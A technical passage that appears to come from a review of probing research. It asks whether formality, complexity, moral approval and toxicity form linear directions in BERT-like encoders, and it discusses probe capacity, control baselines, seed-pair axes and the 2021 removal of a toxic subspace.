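The formula equals the probability of getting at most $d$ heads in $N-1$ fair coin flips. With $N = 2(d+1)$ points there are $2d+1$ flips, so at most $d$ heads means fewer heads than tails. Because the number of flips is odd, there can be no tie, and by symmetry this probability is one half. For BERT-base, a hyperplane can therefore fit half of all labellings of 1,538 points, which is twice the number of points (769) for which it can fit every labelling.

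The chance that a random labelling is separable falls abruptly as points are added. Under the bell-curve approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of university notes, it is about 99.99% with 1,400 points, 6% with 1,600 and below one in $10^{24}$ with 2,000. A perfect split of 1,000 training comments is therefore no evidence, but a perfect split of 2,000 would be remarkable if the labels were balanced.

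Cover's count is only a rough guide to real probes. It concerns perfect separation, but a hyperplane that can't fit 2,000 random labels perfectly can still get well over half of them right. It also assumes the two classes are about equally common. A hyperplane can much more easily separate a small class, such as the 17 or 18 causality words in a training set of 3,561. However, real embeddings often lie close to a lower-dimensional space, which reduces what the probe can fit.

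A linear probe can fit arbitrary labels more easily when it reads more layers. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) looks for signs of machine-written text in the joined vectors of all 12 layers, which give 9,216 numbers per text. A hyperplane in that space can fit any labelling of 9,217 points in general position and half of the possible labellings of 18,434 such points. The study limits this flexibility by first fitting a probe with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, leaving a small set of coordinates to examine.

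### Checks on a probe's accuracy

Testing a probe on held-out texts shows whether it merely memorised its training labels. But held-out accuracy doesn't show whether the encoder had already organised the information or the probe learned the task itself. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) raises this objection, especially against complex probes.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can predict the label of "dog" in a new sentence only by having memorised it, because the label has no linguistic meaning. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of only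 five points, which suggests that it could have learned almost any labelling. Linear probes were the most selective, which is one reason to prefer them.

The method can't be applied directly to toxicity, because words recur in the test data but whole comments rarely do. A probe trained on a random label for each comment would only reach chance accuracy on new comments. One could instead pick random words that are as frequent as common swear words, and train a probe to detect comments containing any of them. If this probe is as accurate as the toxicity probe, the toxicity probe may only be detecting particular words.

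Simple baselines are another way to test the same suspicion. In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) replace the embeddings with random vectors, so that the probe can learn only how common each class is. They retrain every probe 50 times and compare the averages using 99% confidence intervals, because a difference between two single runs may be due to chance. Random vectors are a weak baseline, though, and a classifier that uses only which words or letter sequences a text contains is a stronger one.

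A classifier that uses only word counts sometimes beats one trained on the encoder's layers. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) trained small networks to classify questions using the frozen layers of Glot500, a multilingual encoder. In English, the best layer reached 97.3%, against 83.6% for a linear classifier on weighted word counts. In Arabic, the best layer reached only 85.7%, while the linear classifier reached 90.9% and a non-linear classifier on word counts reached 97.4%. Given these baselines, the encoder's Arabic result is not good evidence that it captured anything beyond vocabulary.

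Letter sequences can be just as effective for style. In *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), a linear classifier on sequences of three to five characters told Proust, Céline and Yourcenar apart with 96.6% accuracy on held-out passages. But each author's passages all came from one book, so subject matter and character names could have helped. When language models rewrote stories about a bus journey in the three styles, the same classifier recognised the intended author 66.4% of the time, still twice the chance rate. The drop may be due partly to poor imitations and partly to the loss of topic clues.

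The last check trains a non-linear probe on the same embeddings. A network with one hidden layer computes $v\cdot\sigma(Ah+c)+b$, where $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function applied to each coordinate. In the example with opposite directions, the toxic texts were at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and the neutral ones at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. No line separates them, but if $\sigma$ turns negative numbers into zero, $\sigma(x-y)+\sigma(y-x)$ is 1 for both toxic texts and 0 for both neutral ones. A network can also use the length of a vector, which a linear probe generally cannot. Klubička and Kelleher found that BERT's vector lengths carry some information about whether a word is out of place in its sentence.

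If the network does clearly better than the linear probe on new texts, the attribute has non-linear structure that the linear probe misses. If the network does worse, that is only weak evidence that the attribute is linear, because a network can closely imitate a linear classifier and so probably overfitted or trained badly. Equal scores support linear readability only if they are high and the network had enough data to find a curved boundary.

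### The layer matters too

*Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) trained classifiers on the averaged token vectors of each BERT layer, with 100,000 training sentences per task. Accuracy at predicting a sentence's length fell from 91% at layer 1 to 59% at layer 9. Over the same layers, accuracy rose from 57% to 91% at detecting swapped neighbouring words and from 55% to 76% at detecting swapped clauses. Accuracy at predicting the tense of the main verb stayed between 87% and 89% throughout.

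The layer at which a style attribute becomes readable may depend on the cues that signal it. Rudeness that consists of swear words could be readable in the earliest layers, whereas sarcasm requires combining several words and would presumably appear later. In a text-generating model, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced a toxicity probe's confidence largely to a few word-level features in the earliest layers. A direction fitted on BERT's last-layer vectors therefore may not be the best one in the model, and if it fails, earlier layers may still contain the information.

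### A linear layer against a small network

Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) ran the broadest recent test of linearity in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*. They averaged the last-layer token vectors of frozen models, including BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and several text generators, and trained a linear layer and a network with one hidden layer on these averages. The labels in their eight datasets are identity groups, such as genders and ethnicities, and in one case dialect. Three of the datasets come from work on hate speech, but the probes trained on them predict which group a comment mentions or targets, not whether the comment is toxic.

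The probes are scored by PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flagged texts that have the label) against recall (the share of texts with the label that the probe flags). A perfect probe scores 1. Random guessing scores about the share of all texts that have the label, so 0.15 can be far above chance for a rare label.

Across all models and datasets, the linear layer did better than the network ($p < 0.01$), but the difference was tiny. Cohen's $d$, which measures a difference in standard deviations, was 0.079, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. The linear layer's advantage was 0.24 for BERT and 0.29 for RoBERTa. For DeBERTa, another encoder trained on similar principles, the network was better by 0.28, so a result for BERT may not hold for similar encoders.

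The averages for BERT and RoBERTa on six of the datasets show how uneven the evidence is:

| Dataset | BERT, linear | BERT, gain from network | RoBERTa, linear | RoBERTa, gain from network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| WinoQueer | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| StereoSet | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.94 | −0.02 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.49 | −0.08 | 0.55 | −0.08 |
| Jigsaw | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
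| ImplicitHate | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −0.01 |

The perfect scores on BIOS are unsurprising because the biographies' gender labels come from pronouns, so a probe only has to detect words like "she". The two probes do about equally badly on ImplicitHate. On SBIC, the third hate-speech dataset, the linear probe scores only 0.18 for BERT and 0.20 for RoBERTa. When neither probe can predict a label well, their similar scores are weak evidence about whether the label is encoded linearly. Schröder and colleagues mention that the information may be missing from the last layer, or that the labels may be too inconsistent for any probe to learn. They found no clear relation between a group's score and how common the group is, so rarity alone doesn't explain the low scores.

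The network did better on two datasets. On Jigsaw, its average advantage across models was 0.47 standard deviations. Jigsaw is also the largest dataset, with 10 to 20 times as many training texts as SBIC or ImplicitHate, so perhaps the others contain non-linear structure too, but the network had too little data to find it. For BERT, however, the network's average gain on Jigsaw rounds to zero. This is the study's most useful evidence for linear directions in BERT, because Jigsaw gave the network its best chance of finding non-linear structure.

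The other dataset was TwitterAAE, which labels tweets as African American English or not. Dialect concerns how something is said, so it is the closest thing to a style attribute in the study. The network's advantage was 0.55 standard deviations, the largest of any dataset, but the raw gain was 0.01 or less for five of the six model families with results and 0.10 for the other. Training failed to converge for many models, and OpenAI's embeddings, the best in most other tests, performed no better than chance. Schröder and colleagues suggest that the last layers of some models may not retain dialect at all.

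They then tested whether the network's gains survive a change of dataset, which would be unlikely if it had only learned the quirks of one set of labels. They trained both probes on one dataset and tested them on the others, using models for which the network had shown some benefit. These included RoBERTa and DeBERTa but not BERT. Networks trained on Jigsaw beat the linear layer by 0.116 on new Jigsaw texts and by 0.039 to 0.070 on the six other datasets, averaged over the models. So the curved boundary did capture something general about the groups. After training on SBIC, the network did worse than the linear layer on nearly every dataset, by as much as 0.144 on ImplicitHate. (Llama-3.2-1B, a text generator, was an exception.)

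These figures compare two probes with each other but don't measure how well either transfers. A linear probe could lose half its accuracy on a new dataset and still beat a network that lost more. Schröder and colleagues report that some groups score high on one dataset and much lower on another, so a group's direction shouldn't be assumed to be fixed.

### Readable style and distances between texts

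Rivera Soto and colleagues' benchmark, STEB, compares 40 ways of representing style. Its probes test linguistic features rather than social groups. They predict 46 quantities, such as the number of syllables, punctuation marks or adjectives in a text, for product reviews, blogs, Reddit comments and Stack Exchange posts. Each quantity is divided into five ranges with equal numbers of texts, so chance accuracy is 20%. The encoders are frozen, and each text's embedding is the average of the last layer's token vectors.

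| Representation | Probing accuracy | Order alignment with distractor |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (cased) | 55.2 | 21.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 57.9 | 20.7 |
| StyleDistance | 57.9 | 44.0 |
| Word, character and part-of-speech sequences | 55.7 | 13.7 |

RoBERTa-base, which isn't in the table, had the highest probing accuracy of all 40, at 61.3. RoBERTa-large equals StyleDistance on probing, even though StyleDistance was trained to place texts of the same style close together and RoBERTa-large was not. Ordinary masked-word training therefore makes a good deal of grammar readable by a probe.

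It is harder to judge whether 55% is good. BERT-large scores slightly below a baseline that counts sequences of words, characters and parts of speech, but this baseline has an unfair advantage because many of the targets are themselves counts of parts of speech. A set of hand-made features from the same software that defines the targets reached only 53.3, which is surprising because those features must overlap heavily with the targets. This low score suggests that the probing procedure loses a lot of information, so BERT's 55.2 may understate what its embeddings contain. The paper also describes the procedure inconsistently, as a logistic regression in the main text and a small neural network in the appendix, so the results are weak evidence for linearity in particular.

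The second column of the table is for the style-matching test with a decoy on the same topic. The model sees an informal and a formal text, for example, and has to put two other texts in the matching order by comparing embeddings. BERT-large manages this in 21.6% of cases and StyleDistance in 44.0%. (RoBERTa-base gets 22.5 on this measure. The figure of 10.27 quoted earlier for the same task averages the datasets differently.)

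The columns differ because a probe can use a single coordinate, while a distance depends on all of them. Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding is 0.5 for formal texts and −0.5 for informal ones, and 20 other coordinates encode topic, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that uses only the first coordinate always classifies formality correctly. But the expected squared distance between two formal texts on unrelated topics is $20\times 2 = 40$, while the squared distance between a formal and an informal text on the same topic is only 1. A search for the text most similar to a formal one will therefore rank an informal text on the same topic above a formal text on an unrelated one.

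Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 doesn't make the probe more accurate, because it was already perfect. But the squared distance between the formal and informal texts on the same topic is now 100, so the formal text is closer to the formal text on another topic. Training a style embedding can likewise make style large relative to topic, even if it adds no information about style. That would explain why StyleDistance ties with RoBERTa-large on probing but does twice as well on order alignment.

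Style can be strong enough to affect distances between embeddings. In *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025) built a corpus that varies style and topic separately, using Raymond Queneau's retellings of one bus journey in 73 styles and 73 news items on various topics by Félix Fénéon. GPT-4o rewrote each set to supply the missing combinations of style and topic. The researchers grouped the embeddings into four clusters by distance alone and scored how well these matched the four sets of texts, from 0 to 1. On the English texts, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored 0.53 and XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.61. The clusters partly match the four sets, but these styles are extreme, and differences between human and machine writing may have raised the scores.

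STEB also contains corpora on formality, politeness and text complexity, but for these it compares embeddings directly instead of training probes. Of the 40 models, RoBERTa-base scored highest on this group (42.5) and BERT-large came second (42.0). Most of these tests have no distractor, so an encoder can do well on them even if its embeddings reflect topic more strongly than style.

### Probes closer to toxicity

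Wang, Sudhakar and Ji trained toxicity classifiers on frozen BERT as part of their attempt to remove toxicity from it. More recently, *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) tested linear probes on a related problem. Implicit hate speech expresses hostility towards a group without relying on obvious slurs, so spotting forbidden words isn't enough to detect it. The study fitted the probes to four frozen embedding models on four datasets and compared them with fine-tuning, using a score that averages performance over the classes.

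The results depended on the dataset. On ToxiGen, a linear probe on frozen NV-Embed scored about three points higher than a fully fine-tuned E5, a smaller encoder. It scored only two points lower than a fine-tuned NV-Embed, so a linear boundary worked nearly as well as fine-tuning for this model. On the implicit-hate corpus that Schröder and colleagues also used, the frozen probe and the fine-tuned E5 scored about the same. On SBIC and DynaHate, the fine-tuned E5 scored higher.

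NV-Embed is a large text-generating model further trained to produce embeddings, so its ToxiGen result doesn't show that BERT has a comparable direction. The losses on SBIC and DynaHate don't show that hate speech there is non-linear either, because fine-tuning changes the embeddings as well as the classifier, and the comparison involves two different models. Isolating non-linearity would require training a linear probe and a small network on the same frozen BERT embeddings and toxicity labels, with enough comments for the network to learn from.

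## Comparisons with human ratings: axes for formality, complexity and moral approval

A linear probe learns from many labelled examples, so it can find a direction that separates them even if the encoder hadn't already organised the attribute that way. An axis built from only five or seven pairs of words is much less able to do this. If it still ranks new words as people do, the direction was probably already in the space. Such axes work for formality and complexity, although on single words BERT's are only slightly better than ranking by word frequency. The nearest equivalent for toxicity is an axis of moral approval, which agrees well with human judgements but depends on the verbs used to build it.

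### Building an axis from pairs of words

Bolukbasi and colleagues popularized the method in their 2016 work on gender, where they subtracted the vector for "she" from the vector for "he". For style, researchers use near-synonyms, so that most of the shared meaning cancels. *Discovering Stylistic Variations in Distributional Vector Space Models via Lexical Paraphrases*, by Niu and Carpuat, looked for style dimensions this way in older vectors that don't vary with context.

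Let $p_i$ be the vector of the more formal word in pair $i$ and $n_i$ that of the less formal one. With $k$ pairs, the axis and the score of a new word $a$ are

$$d = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(p_i - n_i), \qquad \text{score}(a) = \frac{a\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

Suppose there are two dimensions, with "winner" at (1, 2), "recipient" at (3, 3), "test" at (0, 1) and "verify" at (1, 3). The differences are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and their average, (1.5, 1.5), gives the direction of the formality axis. If "buy" is at (2, 1) and "purchase" is at (3, 2), they score 2.12 and 3.54 along this axis, which is the right order. But if "booze" is at (4, 2), it scores 4.24, higher than "purchase". An axis can therefore order every pair of synonyms correctly and still fail to order words on different topics.

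### Ranking single words

Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, gave their axes this harder task. They used 1,160 words that people had rated for complexity and 1,274 rated for formality, with five seed pairs for each attribute:

- Formality: winner–recipient, terrible–disastrous, membership–affiliation, highest–paramount, test–verify.
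- Complexity: work–employment, further–subsequently, strong–powerful, train–railway, shown–indicated.

They compared GloVe, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. To get a single vector per word from BERT and RoBERTa, they collected about ten web sentences containing the word, then averaged its vectors over the top four layers and the sentences.

They also fitted axes to the ratings themselves. If $w_i$ is the vector of word $i$ and $y_i$ its average rating, their FIT method looks for an axis $f$ that minimises

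$$J_f = \sum_i \big(w_i\cdot f - c\,y_i - b\big)^2,$$

where $c$ and $b$ adjust the scale. FIT+SW adds the seed words to the training data, with ratings just beyond the highest and lowest real ones. FIT+SD keeps $f$ close to the seed axis $d$ by minimising

$$J = \alpha J_f + (1-\alpha)\big(1-\cos(d,f)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. FIT+S uses the seeds in both ways.

The table gives rank accuracy, the share of word pairs that a method orders as the ratings do. Guessing scores about 0.5. Erk and Apidianaki held out a fifth of the words at a time and compared each held-out word with all the others. The last column shows a baseline that treats rarer words as more complex or formal.

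| Attribute and vectors | Seeds only | FIT | FIT+SW | FIT+SD | FIT+S | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, GloVe | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Complexity, BERT | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Complexity, RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Formality, GloVe | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Formality, BERT | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
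| Formality, RoBERTa | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

BERT's seed axis for formality gets 64% of the pairs right, and word frequency alone gets 63%. The axis may partly capture word frequency, because "paramount" is rarer than "highest" and "affiliation" is rarer than "membership", so subtracting one from the other captures rarity as well as formality. Comparing only words of similar frequency would test this. In the *CompLex* corpus (2020), simple features such as length, frequency and syllable count also predicted complexity ratings slightly better than word embeddings did, with a mean absolute error of 0.0853 compared with 0.0875.

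An axis fitted only to the ratings barely beats chance for the encoders, but this is weak evidence against a linear direction. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 coordinates, more than the number of training words (about 928 for complexity and 1,019 for formality), so an axis can fit even meaningless ratings. On another dataset, which rates properties of objects such as the danger of animals, Erk and Apidianaki shuffled the ratings among the words and still got a perfect fit.

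Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because GloVe has only 300 coordinates and also does badly without seeds. The loss may contribute, because if $c$ and $b$ are free, setting them and $f$ to zero makes $J_f$ zero without learning anything. The seed axis prevents this by keeping $f$ close to a given direction. With both seeds and ratings, BERT reaches 0.69 on formality, so its space contains a better formality direction than the one derived from the five seed pairs.

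The axes are much worse at predicting how formal a word is. The ratings are standardised, so predicting the average for every word should give a mean squared error of about 1. The lowest error for either style attribute is 1.2, for FIT+S on GloVe, and BERT's lowest are 2.4 for complexity and 3.2 for formality. BERT's seed axes have errors of 123.5 and 215.6, even though Erk and Apidianaki used linear regression to put the scores on the scale of the ratings. Those two errors are hard to explain, since a regression can always predict roughly the average, and the rank accuracies are more trustworthy.

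### What averaging over sentences removes

This experiment can't show whether the formality direction is stable across contexts, because it averages the contexts away. Write the vector of word $w$ in sentence $s$ as

$$h(w,s) = m_w + e_{w,s},$$

where $m_w$ is the same in every sentence and $e_{w,s}$ is the effect of the sentence. If the effects are independent, averaging over ten sentences divides their standard deviation by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. But a toxicity filter has to judge one comment at a time, with the full effect of its context.

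For example, suppose "sick" scores 1 on a formality axis in nine sentences about illness and −2 in one about a guitar solo. Its average is 0.7, which suggests a fairly formal word and hides the slang use. The seed differences are averages too, so they wouldn't show whether the step from "winner" to "recipient" points one way in sports reports and another in medical texts.

Erk and Apidianaki had a good reason to average, since people had rated the words out of context. They also kept only words on which the raters agreed more than usual, which probably removed many words whose formality depends on context. On an axis for animal size, the seed method greatly overestimated "mammoth", perhaps because averaging mixed the animal with the adjective meaning "huge". Measuring stability would require ratings of the same word in different sentences and a separate score for each occurrence.

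### Paraphrases and whole sentences

Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2023), in *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space*, came closer to this by scoring tokens inside real sentences. They built axes for complexity, formality and figurativeness (whether an expression is meant non-literally) from seven seed pairs each. The pairs include "medical practitioner" minus "doctor" for complexity, "respiratory" minus "breathing" for formality and "bright" minus "radiant" for figurativeness.

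The task was to decide which of two texts with similar meanings has more of the attribute, for example whether "You must adhere to the rules" is more figurative than "You must obey the rules". They took the cosine between each token's vector and the axis, and used either the mean or the maximum of these cosines as the text's score. The mean generally worked better. They tested complexity and formality on both short texts (words and phrases) and full sentences, but figurativeness only on sentences.

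The axes beat the frequency baseline with both static vectors (GloVe and fastText) and contextual encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and their multilingual versions). On sentences, the encoders did far better than the static vectors in almost every case. On words and phrases, the static vectors did about as well and sometimes better, including on formality. This matches Erk and Apidianaki's results, where GloVe scored 0.73 on formality and BERT 0.64.

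Lyu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that isolated words are unnatural input for a contextual encoder. That can't fully explain Erk and Apidianaki's results, because their encoders processed each word in real sentences and GloVe still did better on formality. The second is anisotropy, which means that an encoder's vectors lie in a narrow cone and a few coordinates dominate comparisons between them.

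A dominant coordinate can distort an axis built from a few pairs. Suppose formality shifts one coordinate by 1, while an unrelated coordinate has a standard deviation of 10. Averaged over seven pairs, the difference in the unrelated coordinate has a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{2/7} \approx 5.3$, so the axis mostly points along that coordinate. Lyu and colleagues found that correcting for anisotropy improved the encoders' results on short texts, which supports the second explanation.

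Comparing paraphrases is also a lenient test of whether a direction is constant. If the scores are simple projections, an axis orders a pair correctly whenever the pair's difference vector is less than 90 degrees from it. In the earlier example of two forums whose toxicity steps were 79 degrees apart, an axis built in the first forum would have correctly ordered the pair from the second. Lyu and colleagues' results on sentences therefore show that formality tends to shift vectors the same way along the axis, but not whether the shift is nearly the same each time.

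The best layer also depended on the task. For formality in short texts, BERT-base and multilingual BERT did best at layer 0 or 1. Layer 0 contains the vectors before the encoder adds context, so the best axis for short texts was close to a static one. For sentences, RoBERTa-large did best, in its middle or final layers. BERT-large was the best model for figurativeness. Averaging each layer with those below it improved results for most combinations of model and layer on complexity and formality, by 2.8 to 4.3 points on average, but made almost no difference for figurativeness. So even if each of these axes is useful, "the formality direction" refers to a different axis in each setting.

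Neither study covers toxicity. Hayati, Kang and Ungar (2021), in *Does BERT Learn as Humans Perceive?*, included offensiveness, but they compared people's judgements with the importance of individual words in a fine-tuned BERT rather than with an axis. Crowd workers labelled 500 texts and highlighted the words behind their judgements. The offensiveness classifier scored 98.0 on its test set (F1, where 100 is perfect), but the correlation between its important words and the highlighted ones was only 0.088, or 0.224 for words that appear more often. The workers agreed on individual words only 27.7% of the time, so noise explains some of the low correlation. Still, the classifiers often relied on topic words, such as "baseball" for joy, so a model can agree with people about whole texts while using different cues.

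### An axis for moral approval

Like insults, immoral acts rarely have a neutral counterpart to subtract. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, therefore built their "moral direction" from a list of actions instead of pairs. Their supplement lists 64 verbs, including approved (such as "smile"), disapproved ("murder") and neutral ones ("travel"). They put each verb into ten questions, such as "Should I …?" and "Is it okay to …?", and averaged the embeddings.

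They then applied principal component analysis, which needs no labels. If $x_i$ is the averaged embedding for verb $i$ and $\bar{x}$ the mean over all verbs, the first component is the unit vector along which the verbs vary most:

$$m = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert = 1}\sum_i \big((x_i-\bar{x})\cdot u\big)^2.$$

The moral score of a new phrase with embedding $x$ is $x\cdot m$, which the researchers rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The formula doesn't determine the sign of $m$, so someone has to look at the verbs and decide which end means approval. In a forerunner of this work, *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019), negative scores meant approval.

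Schramowski and colleagues used BERT-large with Sentence-BERT, which trains BERT further so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. They cite a score of 76.55 for Sentence-BERT on similarity tests where plain BERT's averaged vectors scored 54.81. The moral direction may therefore result partly from that extra training.

The moral approval direction measures content rather than style, since it scores the action being described. Training a model to represent meaning doesn't seem to make it good at representing style. Rivera Soto and colleagues found in 2026 that all but two of the style-specific models in their benchmark beat the best general-purpose embedding of meaning.

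Schramowski and colleagues asked people 117 yes-or-no questions, such as whether one should kill people and whether one should kill time. Scores on the axis correlated with the share of "yes" answers at 0.78 for 29 students in Germany and 0.79 for 234 online workers from ten countries. The second and third components correlated with the human answers at only 0.03 and −0.01. Schramowski and colleagues write that the first component explains the majority of the variance, but the figure is 25.64%. That isn't a problem in itself, because a direction can track an attribute well even if most of the variance comes from other things.

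Some of the scores show that the axis responds to context:

| Action | Axis | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Every verb in these questions except "acknowledge" was also one of the 64 used to find the axis. The test isn't circular, because the human answers weren't used to calculate the axis, but it provides little evidence about other verbs. A test on 966 pairs of everyday statements from another dataset is more informative. In one pair, the speaker shoots at a paper target in one statement and at a person in the other. Without any training on that dataset, the axis ranked the acceptable statement higher in 84.16% of pairs.

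### Using the moral axis against toxic text

Schramowski and colleagues argue that toxic language violates social norms, so a moral axis should detect it. They used the axis to filter the output of GPT-2, a text generator. At each step, the filter added each candidate next token to the text so far, scored the whole text and rejected tokens that brought the score below a threshold, but it always kept at least five.

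They tested the filter on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 text openings, generating ten continuations for each. They measured how often at least one of the ten was toxic according to Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer. With a threshold of 0, the filter reduced this rate from 71% to 31% for toxic openings and from 29% to 7% for non-toxic ones. Two existing methods, PPLM and DAPT, had rates of 49% and 58% on the toxic openings. The comparison with these methods is less reliable because their results come from the original testbed, where unfiltered GPT-2 had a rate of 87% rather than 71%.

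The result shows that the moral score helps predict Perspective's toxicity score on GPT-2's text. But the filter selects outputs without changing any vectors, so the result is not evidence that either model uses the direction. The filter also doesn't separate abuse from unpleasant subject matter. The researchers chose a threshold of −0.5 to exclude topics such as murder and rape, which a news report can discuss without insulting anyone. They also acknowledge that BERT sometimes mishandles negation, that the axis inherits social biases from BERT's training text, and that Perspective may be biased too.

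### How much depends on the seeds

If an attribute had the same direction everywhere, any reasonable set of seeds should find roughly that direction. Schramowski and colleagues replaced their 64 verbs with three random samples of 64 from the 1,000 most common English verbs, and the correlations with the human answers were 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. When they instead used a new set of clearly approved and disapproved verbs that shared none with the original set, the first component correlated at 0.92 with the original one.

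These results need not conflict, because the first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, which depends on the list of verbs. Suppose disapproval shifts a verb's vector by a distance $D$ along one coordinate, and a share $q$ of the verbs are disapproved. The shift adds $q(1-q)D^2$ to the variance along that coordinate. With half the verbs disapproved, this is $0.25D^2$, so $D$ has to exceed 2 to outweigh an unrelated coordinate with a variance of 1. With only a tenth disapproved, $D$ has to exceed about 3.3. The moral direction could therefore exist without being the first component for a random list.

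The correlation of 0.92 is better evidence of stability, but it covers only one encoder and one set of question templates. Both lists also came from the same earlier collection of approved and disapproved verbs.

For axes built from word pairs, averaging can hide how little the pairs agree. Suppose all the differences have length 1, any two of them have cosine $c$, and whatever they don't share is perpendicular. The cosine between the average of $k$ differences and the shared direction is then

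$$\sqrt{\frac{kc}{1+(k-1)c}}.$$

If $c$ is 0.2, any two pairs are about 78 degrees apart, yet the average of five has a cosine of 0.75 with the shared direction. An axis that ranks words fairly well is therefore weak evidence that every pair differs by the same step. Comparing axes built from different seeds reveals more, because two axes from separate sets of five pairs would have a cosine of only 0.56 in this example.

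Erk and Apidianaki note that the choice, number and order of seed pairs strongly affect an axis. They describe a test proposed by Lucy and colleagues, which leaves out one seed at a time and checks whether it falls on the correct side of an axis built from the rest. Some attributes seem less sensitive to the seeds, such as the intensity of adjectives like "good" and "awesome", for which Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that one pair can do almost as well as a whole corpus.

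Erk and Apidianaki tested 50 cases on the object properties, and combining seeds with human ratings improved on seeds alone in all of them. The gain averaged 27.3 percentage points in the fifth of cases where seeds alone had done worst and 1.7 points in the fifth where they had done best. A seed axis may therefore fail because the seeds are bad rather than because the direction is missing. The gain for formality in BERT was five points. Repeating that experiment with several other sets of five pairs would show how much of the 0.64 depends on the particular words.

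## The 2021 experiment that removed a toxic subspace from BERT

The studies of word axes cover formality, complexity and moral approval but not toxicity. *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, which three researchers at the University of Virginia posted in December 2021, states the assumption that toxicity is linear most directly. The researchers built a seven-dimensional "toxic subspace" from pairs of texts, removed it from BERT's embeddings, and counted how many toxic comments a classifier still flagged. The number fell almost to zero, even on corpora that weren't used to build the subspace. However, the classifier also stopped wrongly flagging neutral comments, so the removal may have lowered every text's score instead of erasing toxicity.

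### Making the pairs

Wang and colleagues masked the toxic words because insults have no neutral equivalents that could replace them. A toxicity classifier scored the text with each token masked in turn, and the algorithm kept the mask that lowered the probability of toxicity most. It repeated the search on the masked text until the probability fell below 0.25. After each round, it compared the embeddings of the masked and original texts, and it discarded the text if their similarity started to fall.

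This procedure is greedy, so it can stop too early. In "your defense of trump is simply pathetic really pathetic", it masks the first "pathetic" and leaves the second. In another comment, it masks "stupid" and "hateful" but leaves "clueless". It can also mask harmless words, such as the "oh" in "you can't be this stupid oh right this is oregon". Wang and colleagues argue that principal component analysis averages out a moderate number of these mistakes, which is reasonable if the mistakes aren't systematic.

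The masking classifier came from earlier work by Dixon and colleagues and uses GloVe vectors. Protected groups appear equally often in the toxic and non-toxic comments it was trained on, so that it doesn't mask a group's name as if it were an insult. It was 95.2% accurate on the Wikipedia comments, 90.2% on Civil Comments and 90.8% on RealToxicityPrompts. The same classifier made the pairs for all three corpora, so all three subspaces depend on which words it classifies as toxic. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the pairs had been built independently.

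### From pairs to a subspace

Wang and colleagues took BERT's embedding of each toxic text, $t_i$, and subtracted the embedding of its masked version, $m_i$, to get a difference vector, $d_i = t_i - m_i$. They then ran principal component analysis on all the $d_i$ and their negatives, $-d_i$.

Adding the negatives keeps principal component analysis from discarding the average difference, which is what one wants to find if toxicity is a constant offset. The analysis normally starts by subtracting the average vector, but with the negatives included, that average is zero. However, the analysis can no longer tell a common step from steps in opposite directions, like those in the earlier example of two forums.

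Wang and colleagues kept 32 components and selected seven. They preferred components from which they could reconstruct $d_i$ using the toxic embedding, but could not reconstruct $-d_i$ using the masked one. They describe this as isolating the toxic direction from the non-toxic one. For a single component $v$ of length 1, the gap between the two squared errors simplifies to

$$\sum_i \lVert d_i - (t_i\cdot v)v\rVert^2 - \sum_i \lVert -d_i - (m_i\cdot v)v\rVert^2 = \sum_i (m_i\cdot v)^2 - \sum_i (t_i\cdot v)^2.$$

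So the rule picks components along which toxic texts lie further from zero than their masked versions. It can't distinguish a toxic direction from a non-toxic one, because $v$ and $-v$ lie on the same line.

The rule for choosing components was enough only for Wikipedia. Wang and colleagues had to choose by trial and error after the third component on Civil Comments and after the second on RealToxicityPrompts. They tuned these choices on the same validation texts they used for the within-corpus results, so those results are probably too favourable. They stopped at seven components because more added little.

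To clean an embedding $w$, they subtract its projection onto the seven chosen components:

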